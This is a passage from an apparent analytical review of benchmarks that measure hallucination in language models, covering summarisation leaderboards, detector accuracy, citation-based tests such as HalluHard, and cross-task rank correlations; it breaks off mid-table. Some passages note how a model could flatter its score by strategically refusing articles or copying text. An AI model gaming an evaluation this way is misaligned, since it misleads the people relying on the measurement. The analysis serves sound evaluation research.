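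Eleven of the 17 outside facts came from one small model, OLMo 7B. In a separate sample of 50 flagged claims from OLMo, 23 (46%) were outside facts. If the same share applied in the first sample, about 24 of the 100 claims came from OLMo, which is roughly what we would expect from the models' hallucination scores. That would leave 76 claims from the other nine models, of which only six (8%) were outside facts. So for most of the better models, HALoGEN's summarisation task seems to be almost entirely a test of reading.

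Seven of OLMo's 23 additions were about time, such as the year 2016 in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. Twenty of the 23 contained a fact specific enough to look for in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues checked ten relevant documents for each fact and found no evidence for any. OLMo may have invented these facts rather than remembered them, although ten documents per fact is a small search.

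The 17% may be too low because the sample contains only flagged claims. A language model judge might pass an added fact because it is true, even though the article doesn't mention it. Discarding the ambiguous claims probably removed some plausible additions too.

Simplified texts contain different kinds of errors. In a parallel analysis of 100 flagged claims, 49% involved inserted information, 49% involved substituted information, and 7% involved deleted information. The figures total more than 100% because a claim can have more than one error. Nearly all the insertions introduced a new idea, and nearly all the substitutions substantially changed the main idea of the text. A deletion counted only if it left an unsupported claim, as when "the drug helps some patients" becomes "the drug helps patients".

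The categories in the two analyses don't match exactly, but additions seem more common in simplified texts than in summaries. This makes sense, because a model can shorten an article just by leaving things out, while making a text easier to read often means explaining it. For example, one of HALoGEN's passages calls a stroke a medical emergency. If a model adds the helpful explanation that a stroke cuts off blood to part of the brain, and the passage doesn't mention this, the addition counts as a hallucination under HALoGEN's rule.

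### Is an added fact a hallucination or a failure to follow instructions?

Fan and colleagues object to all tasks with a supplied source. They argue that grounding in a text is closely tied to the ability to follow an instruction to use only that text, so a score may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate. For example, a model that knows the year of an election and adds it to a summary has broken the instruction without making anything up.

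For HALoGEN, the objection is even stronger, because its prompts never tell the model to use only the source. The summarisation prompt asks only for a concise summary, and the simplification prompt asks for a more readable text with the same core meaning. HALoGEN therefore penalises a model for adding a true fact even though the prompt didn't forbid it. By contrast, Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard of summarisation models with a much more explicit prompt. It tells the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything and not to use its internal knowledge.

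However, the objection applies only to added facts. A summary that gives the wrong driver as the winner of a race is wrong whatever the prompt said. Misreadings of the source made up 83% of the flagged claims in HALoGEN's summaries. Some of the added facts are also false, so they would count as hallucinations in an open-domain task.

Another, more practical reply is that users need models to have this ability. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in that particular contract. If the model adds a clause that most such contracts contain but this one doesn't, the lawyer is likely to believe it. Whether the model invented the clause or failed to follow instructions matters much less to the lawyer than to a researcher who wants to know why models make things up. For the researcher's purpose, Fan and colleagues seem to be right.

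Designers could separate the two abilities with fairly little extra work. They could run the same articles with and without the instruction to use only the text. If some additions disappear when the instruction is present, the model was able to avoid them but needed the instruction to do so. Designers could also report claims that the source contradicts separately from claims that are missing from it. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that already distinguishes the two before merging them in its final verdict, so a benchmark could publish both rates.

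### Inferences that divide annotators

In one article in Vectara's dataset, the writer describes having a panic attack in a dorm room at 19. A summary might say that the writer was a student at the time. Most readers would accept this, but the article doesn't say it, and Vectara's prompt forbids inference.

FaithBench, which Bao, Li and colleagues published in 2025, is a dataset of human judgements about hallucinations in summaries. It contains 75 articles, each summarised by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators labelled a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or had no support, "benign" if the article didn't contain the information but general knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if the classification was unclear.

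In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators chose.

| Label | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 53% |
| Questionable | 67 | 9% |
| Benign | 84 | 11% |
| No hallucination | 203 | 27% |

The share of summaries with a hallucination is 73% if all three kinds count, 62% if benign ones are excluded, and 53% if only unwanted ones count. The ranking of the ten models also depends on which kinds are counted. The hallucination rates are far higher than for ordinary articles because Bao and colleagues chose articles for which several automatic detectors had often disagreed about the summaries. This choice probably also inflates the share of borderline cases.

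The annotators often disagreed about the benign and questionable cases. A benchmark that labels every claim either "supported" or "not supported" therefore has some noise that a better detector can't remove. Designers can reduce this noise by telling annotators which inferences to allow, but then the score depends partly on that rule.

### How well detectors judge recent summaries

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench mainly to test detectors, and reported that even the best were only about 50% accurate. This was partly because of borderline cases, as they counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent. Tamber and colleagues repeated the test without the questionable and benign summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 50%.

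The table also gives results on summaries from RAGTruth, an earlier dataset with responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. HHEM-2.1-Open is the public version of Vectara's detector, and o3-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 67.7% | 66.7% |
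| Bespoke-MiniCheck, whole summary | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 79.8% | 68.8% |

FaithBench's selection of articles makes these detectors look worse than they would on ordinary summaries, especially HHEM, whose disagreements with other detectors helped decide which articles to include. But even on RAGTruth, GPT-4o made enough errors as a detector to matter when the model being tested rarely hallucinates. Results on other kinds of summary are similar. The detectors that Eliav and colleagues tested on summaries of dialogue had accuracies between 66% and 82%.

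Tamber and colleagues' remedy, FaithJudge, gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with human annotators' labels and the passages they marked as hallucinated, before it evaluates a new summary. With nine annotated summaries as examples and o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted cases and passed 176 of the 203 consistent summaries. Its 74 misses outnumbered its 27 false alarms, so it still reported too few hallucinations. It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries, which were not part of the accuracy score.

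FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the ranking from human labels. It reversed six of the 45 pairs of models, while the original version of Vectara's leaderboard reversed 16 and a random order would reverse about 22. The comparison favours FaithJudge somewhat, because it was given human labels for the same articles. Its main limitation is that people must first annotate several summaries of every article. A new model may also make a mistake that none of the annotated summaries contains.

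FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that Jacovi, Wang and colleagues described in January 2025, tests whether models can ground their responses in long supplied texts. It combines verdicts from three judge models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to limit the effect of any one judge favouring its own responses.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. When Tamber and colleagues tested this with FaithJudge, a majority vote of three models scored 80.7%, slightly more than the best of the three alone (79.5%). Adding o3-mini to the vote gave 80.2%, below the 84.0% o3-mini scored alone. They also found little sign that models favour themselves when judging. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini first and itself second, although o3-mini and another judge both ranked Gemini first. A panel may still be worthwhile for a public ranking, where the companies being ranked have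 reason to distrust a rival's judge.

### Short articles and long documents

Summarising short articles mainly tests whether a model reports names, numbers and events correctly and adds nothing. Vectara's original leaderboard, which started in 2023, used about 1,000 texts from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Half had no more than about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer. Summarising a 42-word text is little more than paraphrasing it, so it isn't surprising that the best models eventually had similar scores.

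Vectara therefore launched a new edition in November 2025 with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are highly complex. One is from a technical manual that explains what each group of pins on a chip controls when a device starts up. General knowledge helps little here, and a model can easily assign a function to the wrong pins. Long documents also require a model to connect statements many pages apart.

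Each model summarises every article in no more than a fifth of its length. A commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. All of these models date from 2025, so the figures don't describe the newest ones.

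These rates should not be compared with the 3% that Ravichander and colleagues reported for GPT-4, because Vectara counts summaries and that study counted claims. If each summary contains ten claims and errors are independent, Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% failure rate for summaries corresponds to errors in about 1.5% of claims. It could therefore make fewer errors per claim than GPT-4 did.

Counting summaries rather than claims also complicates the result on length. If 1% of a model's claims are hallucinated whatever the article, about 10% of summaries with ten claims will contain a hallucination, but about 39% of those with 50 will. Longer articles allow longer summaries, so the rate would rise even if the model read long documents as well as short ones. The same effect could explain part of the gap between models if some write more detailed summaries. Vectara publishes average summary lengths,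 which would help check this, but a rate per claim would be better.

The poor results for reasoning models have other possible explanations. Such models may be more inclined to draw inferences, which the prompt forbids, or they may phrase things in ways that HHEM wrongly rejects. But two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 (9.8%), had lower hallucination rates than GPT-4o (15.9%) on the FaithJudge leaderboard, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). That leaderboard uses different articles, tasks and judges, any of which might explain why reasoning models did better there.

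Refusals can also affect the hallucination rate. Vectara leaves them out of the calculation and lists a model among its top 25 only if it summarised at least 95% of the articles. The 5% of refusals this allows is large compared with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. In the extreme case, a model that would hallucinate on 8% of the articles could decline 5%, all of which it would have got wrong, and score 3/95, or about 3.2%. The FaithJudge leaderboard avoids this by counting invalid responses as hallucinations.

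Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, since high hallucination rates make its products look more necessary, and it recommends those products at the end of its announcement. It keeps the articles and the commercial detector private, which prevents developers from training on the articles but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. The announcement gives no figures for the detector's sensitivity or specificity. However, Vectara staff helped write the paper that showed how weak the public version of HHEM was on FaithBench, which is some evidence of good faith. An independent audit of a few hundred summaries from several models would resolve much of the doubt.

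### Several documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds several passages and the model answers from them. The FaithJudge leaderboard tests this with questions and passages from RAGTruth, and it also has models describe a business from a table of data. Detectors seem to be about as accurate with several passages as with one. On the RAGTruth questions, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 81.6% for a judge without annotated examples. Eliav and colleagues tested detectors on long answers with retrieved passages, and the language models among them were 78% to 87% accurate.

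Tasks that supply several documents can measure whether a model combines sources without mixing them up, for instance by attributing one company's revenue to another. The documents may also disagree, which weakens the assumption that the knowledge source is consistent. If one report says a fire killed 40 people and another says 43, each figure follows from one report and contradicts the other. The best response gives both figures, but a benchmark needs an explicit rule for scoring responses that give only one.

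The search step can also return irrelevant passages. Fan and colleagues keep these retrieval errors separate from hallucinations because they reflect a different ability. A test that gives every model the same fixed set of passages separates the two automatically, but a developer can't use it to measure how often the complete product, including its search step, gives users a wrong answer.

### Omissions

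Like any measure of precision, a check of a summary's claims ignores omissions, even when they make the summary misleading. The writer of the article about panic attacks has learned some simple ways of stopping them, but also calls professional guidance a must. A summary that says only that the writer has learned simple ways to stop panic attacks would pass, because the article entails it, but it could lead readers to think that professional help is unnecessary. HALoGEN's category of deletions doesn't cover this case, since the remaining claim is supported.

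Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could also technically avoid hallucinations by copying part or all of the article. Vectara's length limit rules out copying all of it, but a program that returned the first few sentences of each article would still do very well.

Reference facts are easier to list for a supplied text than for an open question, because the text contains a limited number of facts. Annotators could list each text's essential points once, including any conditions on its advice, and designers could reuse the list for every model. Long texts would cost more to annotate, and annotators would sometimes disagree about what is essential.

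## What can open-domain generation measure?

An open-domain prompt might ask for a biography of Ines Varholm without supplying her encyclopaedia entry. The model then has to get the facts from its training or a search engine, whereas a summarisation test gives every model the same facts. The open-domain score depends on what the model learned in training, whether it searches, how much it writes, and what the detector's knowledge source covers. The score alone doesn't show which of these accounts for a difference between two models.

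### Knowing, searching and declining

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect of declining to answer by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The two models seem to have about the same factual knowledge, but o4-mini hallucinated almost three times as often because it guessed instead of declining. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right.

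When a model can search the web, a short factual question mostly tests whether it can find the right page and copy the answer from it. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The benchmark's own error rate is about 3%, so hardly any room for improvement remains.

Long responses are harder to interpret because a model can leave out claims in which it has low confidence without declining the prompt. The choice of prompts also matters more than in summarisation, since a model's knowledge may be thorough on one subject and minimal on another.

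### How encyclopaedic topics became easy

Designers started with biographies because Wikipedia covers them fairly well and most of their claims are not matters of opinion. But subjects that Wikipedia covers well also tend to appear all over the web, so they occur many times in models' training data.

OpenAI's charts for GPT-5 confirm the rate of around 1% that Fan and colleagues cite for LongFact. One chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, covers FActScore's biographies and both halves of LongFact, one about concepts and the other about particular things such as people and places. A second chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, repeats the test with web search. Each cell in the table gives the figure without search first, then the figure with search.

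| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 1.9% | 7.8% / 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / not shown | 1.1% / not shown | 5.6% / not shown |
| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.1% | 9.6% / 4.1% | 37.7% / 5.1% |

GPT-4o, which came out the same year as LongFact, did as well on it without search as gpt-5-thinking did more than a year later. So some models were close to the limit of what LongFact can measure long before GPT-5, and it can't show whether GPT-5 improves on GPT-4o. It can still identify models that do unusually badly, such as o3, which hallucinated at least five times as often as GPT-4o.

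Search helped most on biographies. It removed about three quarters of o3's hallucinations on FActScore but only about a quarter on LongFact's concepts. We would expect this if a model's memory often lacks facts about FActScore's obscure people but covers most of LongFact's topics.

### HalluHard's questions and citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding.

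Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, from which Fan and colleagues picked the types of question that invite open-ended answers. They also had a language model write another 50 in the style of past Californian bar exams, and a law student checked these. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic had planned to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model has to say whether the court should admit the testimony. A typical coding question asks for five Scala libraries that synchronize the computers in a cluster.

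After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice, so each conversation has three responses from the model under test.

All prompts except the coding ones require citations. On legal questions, for example, each sentence that relies on an outside source must end with a citation. The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim.

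To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations. They present the limit of five claims per response as a partial remedy for models raising their precision by saying less. The limit only stops long responses from dominating the score. A model still benefits from saying less, because five random claims from a short, cautious response will be accurate more often than five from an ambitious one.

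HalluHard gives no credit for extra supported information. On legal questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references with low reasoning effort and 1,073 with high effort, but its hallucination rate hardly changed (46.2% and 44.8%). The longer, high-effort answers probably contained more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones.

### Results with and without search

The table shows hallucination rates on HalluHard for some of the models. These models all came out between August and December 2025, so the results don't describe the newest systems.

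| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
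| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 61.8% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Unlike LongFact, HalluHard clearly separates strong models from weak ones, and even the best configuration has plenty of room to improve. But its average is hard to interpret because it combines the share of failed claims in three fields with the share of failed whole responses in coding. With coding excluded from the average, search lowered Opus's from 71.5% to 30.6%, but GPT-5.2's only from 60.9% to 45.7%.

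HalluHard counts a true statement as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong paper for it, or if the cited paper supports only part of it. Opus's 30% is therefore the rate at which a reader who checked the citations would find that they don't fully support the statement, and the share of false statements could be a good deal lower. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* overstates the result by describing it as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases.

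The rate rose with search in two cases, by 3.3 points for Opus on coding and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal questions. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. When Fan and colleagues ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three settings for output randomness, its legal scores ranged from 64.6% to 69.4% with no clear trend.

Still, it is surprising that search didn't help GPT-5.2 on law. More reasoning did help, as its hallucination rate on law with high reasoning effort and no search was 25.7%, about 10 points lower than with search at the default effort. Perhaps important cases and statutes are quoted so widely that GPT-5.2 had already learned most of what a quick search would find.

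According to The Decoder, the tests with search used the standard search function in each company's API. The results therefore compare complete products, including how well each search tool works and how readily the model uses it. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

Search made invented references much less common. On research questions, 38.6% of Opus's references failed the check without search, compared with 7.0% with it. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

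The content figure includes most of the invented references, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. We can separate the two problems by subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate and dividing the result by the share of references that passed. For GPT-5.2 Thinking without search, this gives (75.3 − 28.1)/(100 − 28.1), so about 66% of its claims with a real reference went beyond what the reference supports.

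| Research questions | Reference failed | Content failed | Either failed | Unsupported claims among those with a real reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 24% |

With search, the two models were equally good at citing real documents, but GPT-5.2 was twice as likely to attribute a claim to a document that didn't support it. These errors are harder for users to notice than invented references, because the link works and the title looks right.

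Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kinds of sources each model cites. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Many of these are PDFs that the models can't open from a search result, so GPT-5.2 may have been describing papers after seeing only a title and a snippet. Claude relied much more on encyclopaedic pages, which are easier to read and summarise correctly.

If this is right, part of Claude's advantage comes from citing easier sources. A doctor who wants evidence from a clinical trial may not be satisfied with an accurate paraphrase of an encyclopaedia. The judge could also widen the gap, because it is more likely to miss the relevant passage in a long paper than in a short article. A fairer comparison would report content failures separately for papers and for web pages.

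### Why the rates are so far from LongFact's

GPT-5 hallucinates in about 1% of claims on LongFact and 91.1% on HalluHard's research questions. The two benchmarks differ in how obscure their topics are, whether the model must cite sources, what counts as a hallucination, and which detector is used. HalluHard also uses conversations with several turns. Existing results can separate the effects of some of these differences, but only roughly.

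The detector can't explain most of the gap. On the hand-checked sample of research claims, SAFE disagreed with the annotators on 18.2% of content verdicts and HalluHard's judge on 12.1%. Even if all of these disagreements went in opposite directions, the two detectors' hallucination rates on that sample would differ by only about 30 points, while the gap to explain is 90. (OpenAI may have used a more lenient detector than SAFE for its own figures, in which case the detector would matter more.)

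The subject area doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives a hallucination rate of 1.6% for GPT-5 with reasoning on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. On HalluHard's medical questions, which are probably more specialised, the same model's rate was 83.8%.

Requiring citations seems to matter much more. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports a separate test on scientific literature reviews, in which GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong. This was half as many as GPT-4o but far above the 1% on LongFact. A model can reproduce a fact reliably without being able to name the paper that established it, and FActScore-style biographies don't require it to name the paper.

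Invented references account for less than half of HalluHard's failure rate on research questions. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 28.1% of claims had a bad reference, while 75.3% failed overall. In the remaining failures, either the model misdescribed the paper, or its statement was reasonable but the judge required the source to support every detail. The published rates don't separate these two causes.

Two more tests would help. The first is to ask HalluHard's questions without requiring citations and check only whether the claims are true. The second is to require citations on LongFact's prompts and grade the responses with HalluHard's judge. If GPT-5's rate on LongFact then rose to 50%, that would show that obscure topics matter much less than the citations and the strict rule. HalluHard has equal numbers of rarely cited and famous papers, so reporting the research results separately for each group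 would also show directly how much obscurity matters.

### Errors carried between turns

Hallucination rates rose in later turns on law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes because they base each new response on the whole conversation. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first response to research questions reappeared in later responses.

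| Model | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 4% |

The mistakes clearly carry over sometimes, but we doubt that this explains the whole rise. Opus repeated only 10 of its 256 incorrect references, too few to affect its score much. But an early mistake could also lead to new mistakes that this count doesn't include, for example if the model invents a second paper to support the first.

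Another explanation is that the later questions are harder. Fan and colleagues instruct the model that plays the user to ask specific, focused questions, and a specific question about a legal precedent is often harder than a general one. Their coding results support this explanation. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, which they attribute to the tasks narrowing from building a program to fixing one function. Follow-up questions therefore seem to affect difficulty, and in law they can presumably increase it.

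To separate the two explanations, the designers could rewrite the follow-up questions to make sense on their own and ask them at the start of new conversations. Any remaining difference would be due to the conversation history. They could also correct the mistakes in the first response before asking the second question.

The follow-ups also make models harder to compare. Each follow-up depends on the model's previous answer, so every model gets different questions in the second and third turns. A model that mentions an obscure case in its first answer may have to answer a question about that case next, while a model that stays general gets an easier question. This makes the test less controlled but more realistic, since real conversations also work this way. Rates for the first turn alone would allow a comparison on identical questions.

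### Code, judged as a whole

On coding questions, where single claims lose their context, HalluHard's judge reads the whole response and looks for three kinds of error:

- a command that installs a package or version that doesn't exist, such as `pandas-pro`
- an import of something that a package doesn't contain, such as `dataframe` from numpy
- a call to a function that doesn't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, or to a real function with an invented argument

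A response counts as a hallucination if it contains even one error of any kind. Invented function calls, which HALoGEN's lookup can't detect, were more common than the other two kinds. Fan and colleagues see a parallel with citations. Function names and paper titles are repeated all over the web, but what a function accepts or what a paper found usually appears only in the full documentation or paper.

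A rate per response depends on length, as on Vectara's leaderboard. If a program has 20 imports and function calls, and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of such programs will contain at least one error. GPT-5's 50.3% on coding is therefore compatible with a fairly low error rate per function call.

Length might also explain why hallucination rates rose with reasoning in Python. GPT-5's rate rose from 28.7% to 34.7% and GPT-5.2's from 22.7% to 30.0%, whereas reasoning reduced GPT-5's rate in Elixir, R and Scala. If reasoning leads to longer programs, it creates more chances for an error, which could outweigh its benefit in a language the model already knows well. With only 150 responses per language, though, either increase could be due to chance. Reporting the number of function calls checked in each response would help show whether length is the cause.

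### Claims in real traffic

Developers can also check the responses that their users receive. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three measures for prompts from ChatGPT. The model gpt-5-main is the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
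|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is useful because it shows how much a model says as well as how accurate it is. gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than GPT-4o while giving slightly more correct information, so it didn't improve just by writing less. The comparison with o3 is less clear because o3 gave about 0.5 more correct claims per response than gpt-5-thinking.

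The second column shows that the errors were mostly minor or concentrated in a few responses. A typical gpt-5-thinking response had about 7.5 claims. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong and every error were major, about 29% of responses would contain a major error, compared with the 4.8% that OpenAI reports.

These figures are also much higher than those on LongFact. GPT-4o made errors in about 1% of claims on LongFact without search, and in 12.9% on ChatGPT traffic with search available. Ordinary users evidently ask about many things that LongFact's prompts don't cover.

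However, figures from different editions don't seem to be comparable. According to Aigazine, a later OpenAI system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) gives the following results for prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

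GPT-5 Thinking's share of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% in the earlier chart to 1.1% in the later one, but its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model would normally move both numbers in the same direction, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grading. In the later chart, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than either.

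GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims on these prompts but failed on almost half of the cited claims in HalluHard, even with search. Both numbers could be accurate. The first is more relevant to a person who asks ChatGPT for everyday advice, and the second to a lawyer or researcher who plans to rely on the citations.

Traffic is the best evidence of what users encounter, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check, because the conversations are private and the developer chooses the sample and the detector. Some announcements give even less information, reporting only a relative reduction. According to Signal and Syntax (2026), OpenAI said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. This could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to just under 0.5%, and the difference would matter to a patient asking about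 a drug dose.

OpenAI also reported that its new model made fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If the flagged answers came from older models, that choice of prompts alone would favour the new model. Absolute error rates for both models on a random sample of conversations would be much more informative.

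## Do results on one task predict results on another?

A model's hallucination rate on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another. In HALoGEN, GPT-4's rates ranged from 3% on summaries to 86% on yes/no questions with a justification, though the 86% partly reflects a test in which all questions of the same type had the same right answer. (Ravichander and colleagues give the lower end as 4% in their text but 3% in their table.) Llama-2 7B's rates were 4% on summaries and 51% on biographies. These figures are dated, since they come from about 150,000 responses by 14 models released by 2024.

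*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, treats hallucination as a property of the whole test set-up, including the input, the available evidence and the unit of evaluation, rather than of the model. On this view, we shouldn't expect a model's hallucination rate on one task to match its rate on another. But someone choosing between two models only needs the better model on one task to usually be the better one on the next.

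### Measuring agreement between rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tasks rank the same models. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is the calculation for five of the models tested in HALoGEN, using their utility scores.

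| Model | Summaries | Rank | Biographies | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.97 | 2 | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.96 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.91 | 4 | 0.37 | 5 | 1 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.77 | 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so $\rho$ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

Ravichander and colleagues compared the rankings of all 14 models across tasks. The rankings on summarisation and simplification were very similar, but rankings on biographies only partly predicted rankings on other tasks. The correlations below were recalculated from their rounded utility scores.

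| Pair of tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Biographies and counting questions | 0.95 |
| Summaries and simplified texts | 0.93 |
| Summaries and biographies | 0.73 |
| Impossible lists and impossible meetings | 0.22 |
| Scientific references and impossible meetings | 0.03 |
| Summaries and code | −0.11 |
| Summaries and yes/no questions | −0.46 |

The 0.93 for summaries and simplified texts is unsurprising, because both tasks test how well a model reads a passage. They also share a decomposition engine and a detector, so any bias in these for or against a model would affect both rankings. The 0.95 for biographies and counting questions is more interesting, because those tasks use different detectors. Both require the model to recall facts, such as a person's career or the names of US presidents.

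The low correlations have several causes. On code, all 14 utility scores lie between 0.91 and 0.96, so small errors, including false alarms over import names, can change the models' ranking. The yes/no ranking mostly reflects which answer each model gives by default. Scores on the refusal tasks vary widely but barely correlate with one another. Alpaca 7B, for example, came first on scientific references and last on impossible meetings. These models don't seem to have had a single general tendency to decline when there is no true answer.

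How well one task predicts the other also depends on the score used. Llama-2 70B tied for third on summaries but came tenth on biographies, largely because it declined a third of the prompts. If we rank models by hallucination score, which ignores refusals, it comes fourth on biographies, and the correlation between the two tasks rises from 0.73 to 0.79.

### What 14 models can establish

With 14 models, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.79 to 0.98 between summaries and simplified texts, 0.31 to 0.91 between summaries and biographies, and −0.80 to 0.11 between summaries and yes/no questions. The study therefore shows that results on the reading tasks are strongly correlated, and that results on summaries and biographies are correlated to some extent. It doesn't establish whether the correlation with biographies is weak or strong, or whether the negative correlation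 with yes/no questions is real.

These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the models are independent. Five of the 14 are Llamas, and models from one family share much of their training data and methods.

The group also mixes strong models with very weak ones, which raise the correlation between any two tasks because they do badly on both. Few people need a benchmark to rule these weak models out. Among the ten models with the best summaries, the correlation between summaries and biographies falls to 0.62. A summarisation score is therefore less useful for choosing between two good models than the full-group correlation suggests.

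### Do larger models hallucinate less?

Ravichander and colleagues report that larger models within the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families generally hallucinated less on four of the six tasks that call for an answer. Comparing models within a family avoids confusing the effect of size with differences between companies.

| Task | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
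| Code | 6% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
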